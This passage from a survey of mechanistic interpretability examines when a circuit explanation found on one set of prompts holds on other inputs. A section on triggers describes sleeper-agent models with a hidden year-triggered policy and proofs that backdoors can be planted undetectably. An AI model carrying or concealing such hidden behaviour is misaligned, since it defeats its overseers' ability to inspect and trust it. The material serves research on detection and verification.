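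He and colleagues tested the theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using tasks on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They wrote down each claim and the number of experiments they predicted it would need before testing it on newly drawn prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments for each, and 89 percent of these counts fell within the predicted range. The three claims they could not certify all had a threshold of 0.98, and the best sets had measured success rates between 0.9804 and 0.9810. At a true rate of 0.9804, the formula gives a minimum of about 730,000 experiments, well over the limit of 200,000.

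The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the best estimate is above the threshold. This practice was tested on false claims, where the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38 percent of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16 percent of the time. One reason is that the researcher tries many sets and keeps the best result, which is often partly luck. The certificates made no such mistake in 3,600 trials on false claims.

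The number of experiments needed also depends on the logical form of the claim. Showing that some set of at most three heads suffices requires finding only one such set, while showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. For recalling capital cities in a model with 3 billion parameters, certifying that some set of three heads suffices took 100 experiments. Ruling out all 576 single heads took 1,152, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456. Each pair needed only about two experiments because a pair that fails twice in a row is very unlikely to have a success rate of 0.9.

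Each certificate applies to the population of prompts the researchers sampled. For the indirect-object task, they generated prompts from 12 templates, 149 names, 16 places and 16 objects. If the objects are equally common, each appears in 6.25 percent of prompts, so a set of heads could fail on every prompt containing one particular object and still have a success rate above 0.9. Likewise, a pair of heads the researchers ruled out might work every time on some rare kind of prompt.

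Raising the threshold toward 1 brings the claim closer to a worst-case claim, and the same formula gives the number of experiments needed. For a set that never fails, μ is 1, and with a threshold of 1 − η the distance is −ln(1 − η), or about η. The minimum number of experiments is then about 3/η, which is the earlier rule for tests without a failure. To rule out even one failure among N equally likely prompts, η must be no larger than 1/N, so the minimum is about 3N. For the 103 million template sentences, that is about 309 million random tests, three times as many as running every sentence once.

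## What happens to a circuit when the prompt changes

Adding the words "Mary was happy" to an indirect-object prompt takes it outside the 103 million sentences that the templates can produce, so no number of tests on those sentences covers it. Researchers can still run the circuit on the new prompt and compare it with the full model. There are four possible outcomes:

- The model uses the same mechanism as before, and the circuit still describes it.
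- The model uses the same parts, but with connections that the circuit leaves out.
- The model uses a different mechanism.
- The circuit gives the right answer only because of how the test works, by a route the model does not use.

A faithfulness score alone often can't distinguish these outcomes.

### Repeating the indirect object

Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name even when both names are repeated, which the three-step algorithm can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the published circuit on such prompts. They put "Mary was happy" just before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. A harder version also included "Mary sat on a bench".

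With two mentions of Mary, the model's average logit difference was 2.12, which gives "Mary" about 89 percent of the probability that the two names share. With three mentions, the difference was 1.23, or about 77 percent. The published circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the model did:

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Published circuit | Faithfulness | Extended circuit | Faithfulness |
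|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 | – | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 | 1.62 | 0.765 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match scores 1.

The circuit outperforms the model because of the ablation. In the original prompts, only John occurs twice, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" into the duplicate-token heads but not the corresponding paths from other words. The test replaces the signals on those other paths with averages, which erases the information that Mary also occurs twice in the changed prompts. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about John, so they suppress "John" and the name movers copy "Mary".

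Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. It amounts to giving the circuit the answer, because choosing which paths to keep requires knowing which name is wrong. In the full model, which gets no such help, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", whereas in the circuit the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be how the model usually gets the right answer.

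Repeating the original search on the new prompts found the same 26 heads and no new name movers. The published circuit has 110 connections. The extended circuits have 10 more for prompts that mention Mary twice and 20 more for prompts that mention her three times. The extra connections carry information about the later mentions of "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Adding them makes the circuit worse at the task, because the S-inhibition heads now partly suppress the right name, as they do in the full model.

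With two mentions, the extended circuit matches the model's logit difference only slightly better than the published circuit does. It is 0.50 below the model's, while the published circuit is 0.60 above. The attention patterns are better evidence that the model uses the extra connections. With three mentions, the extended circuit also scores clearly better, reducing the gap from the model's logit difference from 1.95 to 0.25.

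Neither circuit comes with a full account of how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name comes first. In the published account, that head helps mark a name for suppression, so attending to the first name would seem to hurt performance when that name is the right one. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work.

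The paper concludes that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is a fair description of its heads, which the model reuses. But when the prompt mentioned Mary twice, neither the published set of connections nor the three-step algorithm still described the model.

### Circuits tested on variants of their task

Rai and colleagues ran a much broader test with their 32 task variants on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Paired variants differ in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of the names, or whether an addition problem uses symbols or words. For each pair, the researchers found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. Each circuit contained 5 percent of the model's connections.

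They compared each borrowed circuit with the circuit found on the target variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness was lower by more than the noise from sampling test prompts (median 5.6 percentage points).

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
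| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. In this task, the model is given a list such as "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H" and must recall what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although most people would call these the same task.

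Not every failure was this large. With noise of 5.6 points, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would count as one.

A model may be using a single mechanism even when transfer works in only one direction, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs and something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. These include a pair in which first names were replaced with labels such as "Person X".

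A circuit found on one set of prompts sometimes fails on another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies circuits that distinguish living from nonliving things. These circuits often transferred when either the prompts or the type of answer changed, but often failed when both did, even though the full models could still do the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines a circuit found on a single sentence about senators who like to watch television. On a second sentence that also tested subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 favored the correct kind of verb by 0.12 in probability, but the first sentence's circuit favored the wrong kind by 0.22. The second sentence's own circuit favored the correct kind by 0.07, and it also worked on the sentence about senators.

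A circuit can also fail to transfer because of flaws in the search method. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) started with 12 heads that handled the simplest sentences about as well as the full model did, then added heads for harder sentences. For plural subjects, 23 heads reached an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the full model. Africa doubts that such poor circuits support any conclusion about the model, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination.

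### Two mechanisms in one circuit

If researchers search for a circuit on a mixture of prompts, a good score doesn't show that the model treats them all alike. Rai and colleagues mixed pairs of tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit on each mixture. Here are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
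|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both with the same number of connections. About 28 percent of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, so it is largely a combination of the two. Someone who had only the mixed circuit and its scores might well mistake it for one mechanism.

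A circuit can work well on a task that supplied only a minority of the prompts used to find it. In GPT-2, a circuit found on sequence-completion prompts alone did worse than the baseline on the indirect-object task. When 30 percent of the prompts came from the indirect-object task, the circuit was 88 percent as faithful on that task as a circuit found on it alone. Mixing prompts doesn't always work this well. With a cruder search method, one circuit found on a mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

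To separate mechanisms within a dataset, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter on each one, then looked for a circuit in each group. The groups matched the variants well for the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. The method therefore seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

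### The same parts in a different task

A model can also use the same parts for tasks that look unrelated. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with one called Colored Objects. In a typical Colored Objects prompt, the model reads a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the color of the pencil. The paper uses GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and first confirms that the larger model has a similar indirect-object circuit.

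Of the 32 attention heads that were among the most important for at least one of the tasks, 25 were important for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy a word into the output. The tasks differ mainly in which heads direct the mover heads. Inhibition heads direct them away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task, while in Colored Objects, what the researchers call content-gatherer heads collect information from the question and direct them toward the right color. When the researchers blocked the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among three colors.

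Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this way. The researchers note that the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviors with the indirect-object circuit.

GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on Colored Objects was 49.6 percent without intervention. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colors and didn't help. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colors: the three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

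The gain is weak evidence about how the model works, because the researchers used the right answers to choose where the heads should attend. The change in the mover heads is more informative. They paid less attention to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. So the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads works in both tasks, even though the model uses it well in only one. A circuit found on one task helped the researchers predict the effect of an intervention on another, although they still had to find the content-gatherer heads separately.

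### Different circuits for one mechanism

Circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Their prompts contain five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew from all four. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

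Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 37 percent for circuits from different bands and 39 percent for circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently, since most of the variation came from the search.

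Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between bands had any function. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the connections' own condition

In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 in the connections' own condition and 0.733 in the others, an efficiency of 97 percent. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81 percent. Connections that supposedly belonged to one kind of word therefore helped almost equally with all kinds. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

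In a further test that didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The researchers attribute the differences between circuits to redundancy. Their search removes connections one at a time. If two routes do the same job, the search can remove either one, and a small difference in the prompts can determine which one it removes.

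To check that these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorized table. A cue at the start of each prompt marked which rule applied. In six of the transformers, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating MLPs did the opposite. The tests detected this difference in all six. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6 percent, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

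Overlap between circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether their mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues' results also suggest this, since median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55), though it was lower for pairs that transferred neither way (0.45). The failed transfers are much better evidence of different mechanisms.

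The two groups' findings are compatible. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the prompt's layout, whereas many of Rai and colleagues' variants changed the layout or the number of items to keep track of. In the copying task, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common words, and they transferred better to common words than the common-word circuits did to rare words. Circuit size could explain some of these one-way transfers. It can't explain the ones Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits all made up the same fraction of the model.

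### The same heads with different signals

The same heads may respond to different information on different prompts. Franco and colleagues trace which earlier outputs cause a head to attend where it does, so they can compare the signals between heads as well as the heads themselves. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names determined which signals one name mover received. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead grouped by the wording of the template. So a change of prompt that makes little difference in one model can matter in another.

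They also translated the indirect-object task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on a multilingual model, mGPT. The model reused components across the four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. Prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed the most. Closely related languages tended to have similar circuits, although this rests on only six pairs of languages.

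Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another. Rai and colleagues partly fill this gap. They tested seven pairs of indirect-object prompt groups in GPT-2 small, and circuits didn't transfer both ways in any pair. One pair consisted of the two name orders, so the circuit from at least one order was noticeably worse on the other.

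Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on the claim. "This head copies the name it attends to" can be true for both orders, while an explanation of why the head attends to that name may be true for only one.

### Telling the four outcomes apart

| Outcome | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Circuits found on either version work on the other, and swapping activations between the versions has the same effect as swapping them within one |
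| Same parts, new connections | The circuit no longer matches the model, but adding a few connections between the same heads brings it close |
| Different mechanism | Circuits fail in both directions, and ablating one group of parts impairs only one version |
| Success created by the test | The circuit's heads behave differently from the same heads in the full model, and its advantage disappears when the ablated signals return |

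A score well above 1 is a warning that the test itself may have caused the circuit to succeed, but the same problem can occur without a high score. Suppose GPT-2 small had done better on prompts that mention Mary twice, with a logit difference of 2.72. The published circuit would then have scored exactly 1, even though it still reached the answer without the signal about Mary. Comparing the circuit's attention patterns with the model's would reveal the problem, but comparing their answers would not.

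Tests that are too coarse can make new connections look like the same mechanism. Many circuit studies keep all of a chosen component's output, even along connections that the search did not select. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

Makou and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, because it keeps or removes a connection at every position in the text at once. The connections that Nainani and colleagues added for the second "Mary" lead into heads that already received the same kind of information from the second "John". A method that ignores position could treat both as one connection and miss the change. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they found that the positions where shared connections mattered differed slightly between frequency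 bands.

Evidence of a different mechanism is most convincing when it doesn't depend on the circuit search. Researchers got such evidence by ablating whole groups of parts in the small transformers with two rules, which they had designed to have separable mechanisms. For most of the variants in pretrained models, the only evidence so far is that one circuit works less well than another. This could be due to a different mechanism, a few missing connections or a poor search.

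## How mechanisms that act only on some inputs defeat an extension

An explanation can be correct for every input in its domain and wrong for inputs just outside it. This happens when the network contains an input-specific mechanism, a part that affects the output on some inputs but has no effect, or a different one, on others. It can also happen when the explanation omits something that never varied in the test data. The two causes require different tests.

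### A neuron that never switches on

One ReLU neuron is enough to cause the problem. Consider a small network that computes

f(x) = x + M · ReLU(x − 10)

where M is a fixed weight, and suppose researchers study it on inputs from 0 to 10. The neuron's input is never positive on this domain, so it outputs zero and f(x) = x. "The network copies its input" is then a locally complete explanation. Its error is exactly zero on every input, and a proof covering the domain would confirm it.

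No ablation on this domain can reveal M, because zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the neuron's output of 0 with another 0. Methods that estimate importance from gradients also fail, because a small change to M has no effect on any output on the domain. Yet f(11) = 11 + M, so if M is 1,000, the network outputs 1,011 where the explanation predicts 11.

Testing any input above 10 would reveal the neuron, and so would reading the weights, which show that it switches on when x is greater than 10. Reading the weights is much harder in a deep network, where a neuron's input depends on all the layers before it. Researchers would have to work out which combinations of activations an input could produce.

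Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of a network they examined. For example, researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. The choice of inputs also matters. The silent neuron's score is zero on the whole domain, so researchers could examine every component with a nonzero score and still miss it.

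### Triggers

Someone training a model can deliberately create such a mechanism by making a hidden behavior depend on a trigger. Tests outside the domain reveal the behavior only if they include the trigger. A trigger of three specific GPT-2 tokens at the start of a prompt would appear in about one in 10¹⁴ random prompts.

The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden policy when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected the hidden policy with simple probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) described a method that found prompts close to the trigger of a rebuilt sleeper agent without ever activating the hidden policy.

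Detection is not always feasible, however. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger mechanism in any model so that nobody can feasibly find it through queries. It proves the same for certain simple types of model even when the person searching has full access to the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule.

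Kaneko's result doesn't cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. So for models with the strongest kind of hidden backdoor, inspecting the finished network can't support a claim about all inputs. Support would have to come from elsewhere, such as a check on how the trainer produced the model.

### Heads with several jobs

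A component can also be active throughout the domain and do something different elsewhere. Attention heads are well suited to this because they can write unrelated kinds of information in different directions, which later components can read separately. A single neuron can't do this, because its output only scales one direction. If the domain involves only one of a head's functions, ablation measures only that function, and a label based on it fits perfectly on the domain.

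*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that continues sequences such as "first, second" and also completes acronyms. After a phrase like "the First Limited Corporation", either "Second" or "FLC" could come next.

The four-layer transformer that contains the Python documentation circuit has an attention head that behaves in at least three ways. It attends to the last few tokens in some contexts, acts as an induction head in others, and at some line breaks attends to an earlier line with a larger indentation. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text cut the model's accuracy from 93 to 25 percent on prompts that needed induction, and from 100 to 4 percent on prompts that needed the indentation pattern. A researcher who tested only one of these two kinds of prompts would have no evidence of the behavior needed for the other.

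A newer example comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Earlier research had found an attention head that helps the model track the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the same head on a broad sample of text and found two more functions. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776" for 1776, and the head attends from the second token to the first. The head also links the parts of long words that the model splits, such as "interpret" and "ability".

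Knowing the head's function was not enough to predict which inputs would trigger it. When the researchers varied only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the examples of years and an analysis of the features involved were consistent with it handling every year from 1000 to 1999.

Even a very good result on controlled prompts can describe only part of a head's behavior. For another head in the same model, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Its behavior on ordinary text was much less clear. Some examples didn't involve places, and in others the head linked places in the same region. The researchers think they isolated only part of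 what the head does with places.

A component found to have a new use may still have only one function. Earlier research had identified a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues analyzed, the head seemed to have the more general function of finding earlier content that the model was about to repeat. Their best guess is that this is its only function, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to check against every example.

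Researchers can find an attention head's other functions by running it on a broad sample of text, if those functions are common enough to appear in the sample. More ablation on the original task can't reveal them, however faithful the circuit is. To find a function's limits, such as the year 1986, researchers also need to vary the relevant part of the input systematically.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

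A network that adds modulo 113 uses one method for all pairs of numbers, so evidence about how it adds 50 and 80 is also evidence about how it adds 51 and 80. If a network instead used a separate rule for each small region of a task, evidence about one region would be only weak evidence about the others.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each apply to only some inputs. They studied four models on problems that add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers. In Llama3-8B, their circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In the MLP layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for each operation. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to a simple rule, such as activating when the first number is even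 or the result is in a certain range.

The running example is 226 − 68. One neuron is strongly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. That alone doesn't single out the right answer, 158. Suppose that a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. The first two neurons both raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, but all three raise only that of 158, so it gets the largest boost.

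To check that the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and it generally fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct, partly because other rules still supported them. Accuracy fell much further when they instead removed neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

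The rules that apply to a problem do not reliably predict whether the model will solve it. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. One reason may be that the rules are imprecise, so a neuron that is active for most even numbers may be inactive for a particular even number.

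This makes the average faithfulness of 0.96 a weak basis for claims about all arithmetic problems. The researchers used 100 problems per operation to find the circuit and 100 to test it, all of them problems that the model got right. With numbers from 0 to 1,000, there are 501,501 subtraction problems whose result isn't negative. If the test problems were spread evenly over these, only about five would have a result between 150 and 180. Even if the circuit recovered nothing on those five, its average would fall by only about 0.05.

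### A general method for addition?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a more general method. They studied three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities:

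a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers. As a increases, the representation moves steadily in one direction while going around the circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a helix. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. They identify this procedure as the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had proposed for modular addition.

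The evidence for the helix is good, because removing it from a number's representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. The evidence for the Clock is weaker, because the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, so an explanation based on smaller numbers, such as the helix, may not apply to 100 + 5. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a generic summary of the same size was better than the helix at capturing what the model used. A perfect Clock would make no mistakes, but GPT-J answered 80.5 percent of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent, and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. All three models had more trouble with larger numbers.

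The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron whose input is a wave with a period of 10 could appear to follow a rule for results ending in 8. One whose input is a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 could appear to follow a rule for results between 150 and 180. But a pure wave would peak again at 65 and 265, where a neuron that followed the range rule would be silent. Recording the neuron's activity over a wider range of problems would therefore distinguish the two accounts. High average faithfulness is not enough to distinguish them, because a circuit can include the right neurons whichever description is correct.

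### Descriptions that fit narrow data

Sometimes every relevant part of the network is active on the domain, but the explanation describes only what varies there. Superposition can cause this, because a direction that exactly measures one feature on the domain can also respond to a feature that never occurs there.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of this kind of mistake in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers tried to interpret BERT's neurons by looking at the sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and described events, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four datasets, the researchers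 found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activations, and similar sentences are close together within it. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be similar, whatever the direction represents. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14 percent of the random sets of sentences.

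Some directions did keep a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. In any one dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9 percent showed it in all four. Testing more sentences from Quora would not have revealed this difference, which appeared only when they used a second dataset.

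A similar problem affects simplified versions of a whole computation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They then simplified the vectors that determine where a head attends, keeping only the directions along which the vectors varied most on the training data. With just four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100 percent of the time on arrangements of brackets seen in training. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original needed.

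Researchers who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the head give all its attention to the position with the highest score, a change that didn't depend on any data. This version matched the original on new arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so relying on it would have led researchers to overestimate the network. Passing one test outside the training data therefore didn't guarantee passing another.

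The researchers found a smaller version of the problem in transformers trained on Java code. When they simplified one head that seems to copy repeated words, the model's predictions of those words matched the original model's 75 percent of the time on Java, but as little as 61 percent on other programming languages. The gap was smaller for predictions that depend mostly on nearby text, such as predictions of spaces and keywords.

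Using more varied data to build the simplification should help but may not be enough, because a feature can be important without varying much. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better.

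New combinations of familiar concepts can cause the same kind of failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines probes trained on data in which concept A occurs with B, and B with C, but A never occurs with C. In a network with superposition, a probe can fit the training combinations well and fail badly on the missing one. Testing on random held-out examples from the same data would not reveal this, because they would lack that combination too. To detect the failure, researchers have to deliberately exclude a combination from training and then test on it.

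## What could justify a claim beyond the tested inputs

Tests on one set of inputs don't establish how a network behaves on others, so extending an explanation to other inputs requires another premise. Researchers can look for one in the network's weights, in tests that span the whole training distribution, in the explanation's record of predicting new cases, or in evidence that the network uses the same mechanism on new inputs as on the tested ones.

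### Global and on-distribution accounts

A network has the same weights on every input, so an account of the weights might apply to every input. In an online discussion of research on narrow sets of prompts, Olah illustrated the appeal of such an account with an example from biology. Suppose a biologist wants to describe how proteins compete to bind to a target. What Olah called the global story is a table of binding affinities, which measure how strongly each protein attaches, plus the rule that a protein with a much higher affinity than another outcompetes it. The on-distribution story is a table of which proteins block which others in practice.

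If two proteins never meet in a living cell, the table of blockers has no entry for them, but a chemist could still use the affinities to predict which would block the other if they were mixed. A biologist who knows the affinities and which proteins meet can also derive the table of blockers. The table isn't enough to recover the affinities, because many different sets of affinities would produce the same table.

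Olah's preference for global accounts came partly from experience. In Anthropic's early days, he looked into how language models do arithmetic by testing them only on arithmetic expressions. He soon had interesting patterns and parts of an explanation, but the explanation did not hold on the full training distribution. The components he thought he understood did other things there, which were often their main function. He called the investigation very casual, so it is weak evidence by itself, though it fits later findings about attention heads with several functions.

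Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asked whether Olah meant that studying a real model on a narrow distribution is no better than studying a small model trained on that distribution. Greenblatt mostly agreed with that view. He wasn't sure the indirect-object circuit was much more interesting than a circuit from a model trained on that task alone. He had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text, and sentences of exactly that form seemed far from central to what GPT-2 had to learn. He still thought narrow studies could help explain why a model behaves strangely on particular inputs, although the explanation would probably have to refer to the model's behavior on a broader distribution.

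Olah replied that he might even prefer the small model. In a large model, broader text can activate overlapping features and circuits that researchers missed. If a small model is trained only on the task, researchers can study its entire training distribution, so their findings are more likely to be true of that model. Those findings may reveal little about real models, but at least that limitation is obvious.

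### What the weights alone don't reveal

A network's weights and input together determine its output. But to extend an explanation, researchers need to tell from the weights what the network would do on inputs they haven't run. They could do this for the single ReLU neuron in the previous section because its only input was the number x. In a deep network, the weights into a neuron show which earlier components activate it, but not which texts activate those components.

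Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher could learn from the neuron's output weights that it promotes "John" without learning about either context. Conversely, an automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

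The weights also contain connections that may never matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights the most natural global components of a network, since they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But features communicate through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. Suppose that feature A writes in the direction w_A and feature B responds to the direction w_B. Their effective connection, or virtual weight, is

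v = w_A · w_B

Because so many directions share so few dimensions, v can be large even if A and B are unrelated. When v is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight. Anthropic researchers had found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens because the two features each weight connects are never active together.

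Researchers would like to remove these weights and keep a simpler network that contains only the circuits the model needs. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study how to identify them. They scored each virtual weight by how much it affects the outputs and whether the effect helps. Removing the weights that do nothing is reasonable for a claim about average behavior on ordinary text, but it isn't safe for a claim about all inputs, because an unusual input could activate A and B together, and an attacker could search for such an input. An explanation that holds on every input would have to keep the connections that make the weights hard to read.

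### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to make the weights readable by splitting them into parts. In the framework that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build on, the network's full set of parameters θ is a sum of components:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

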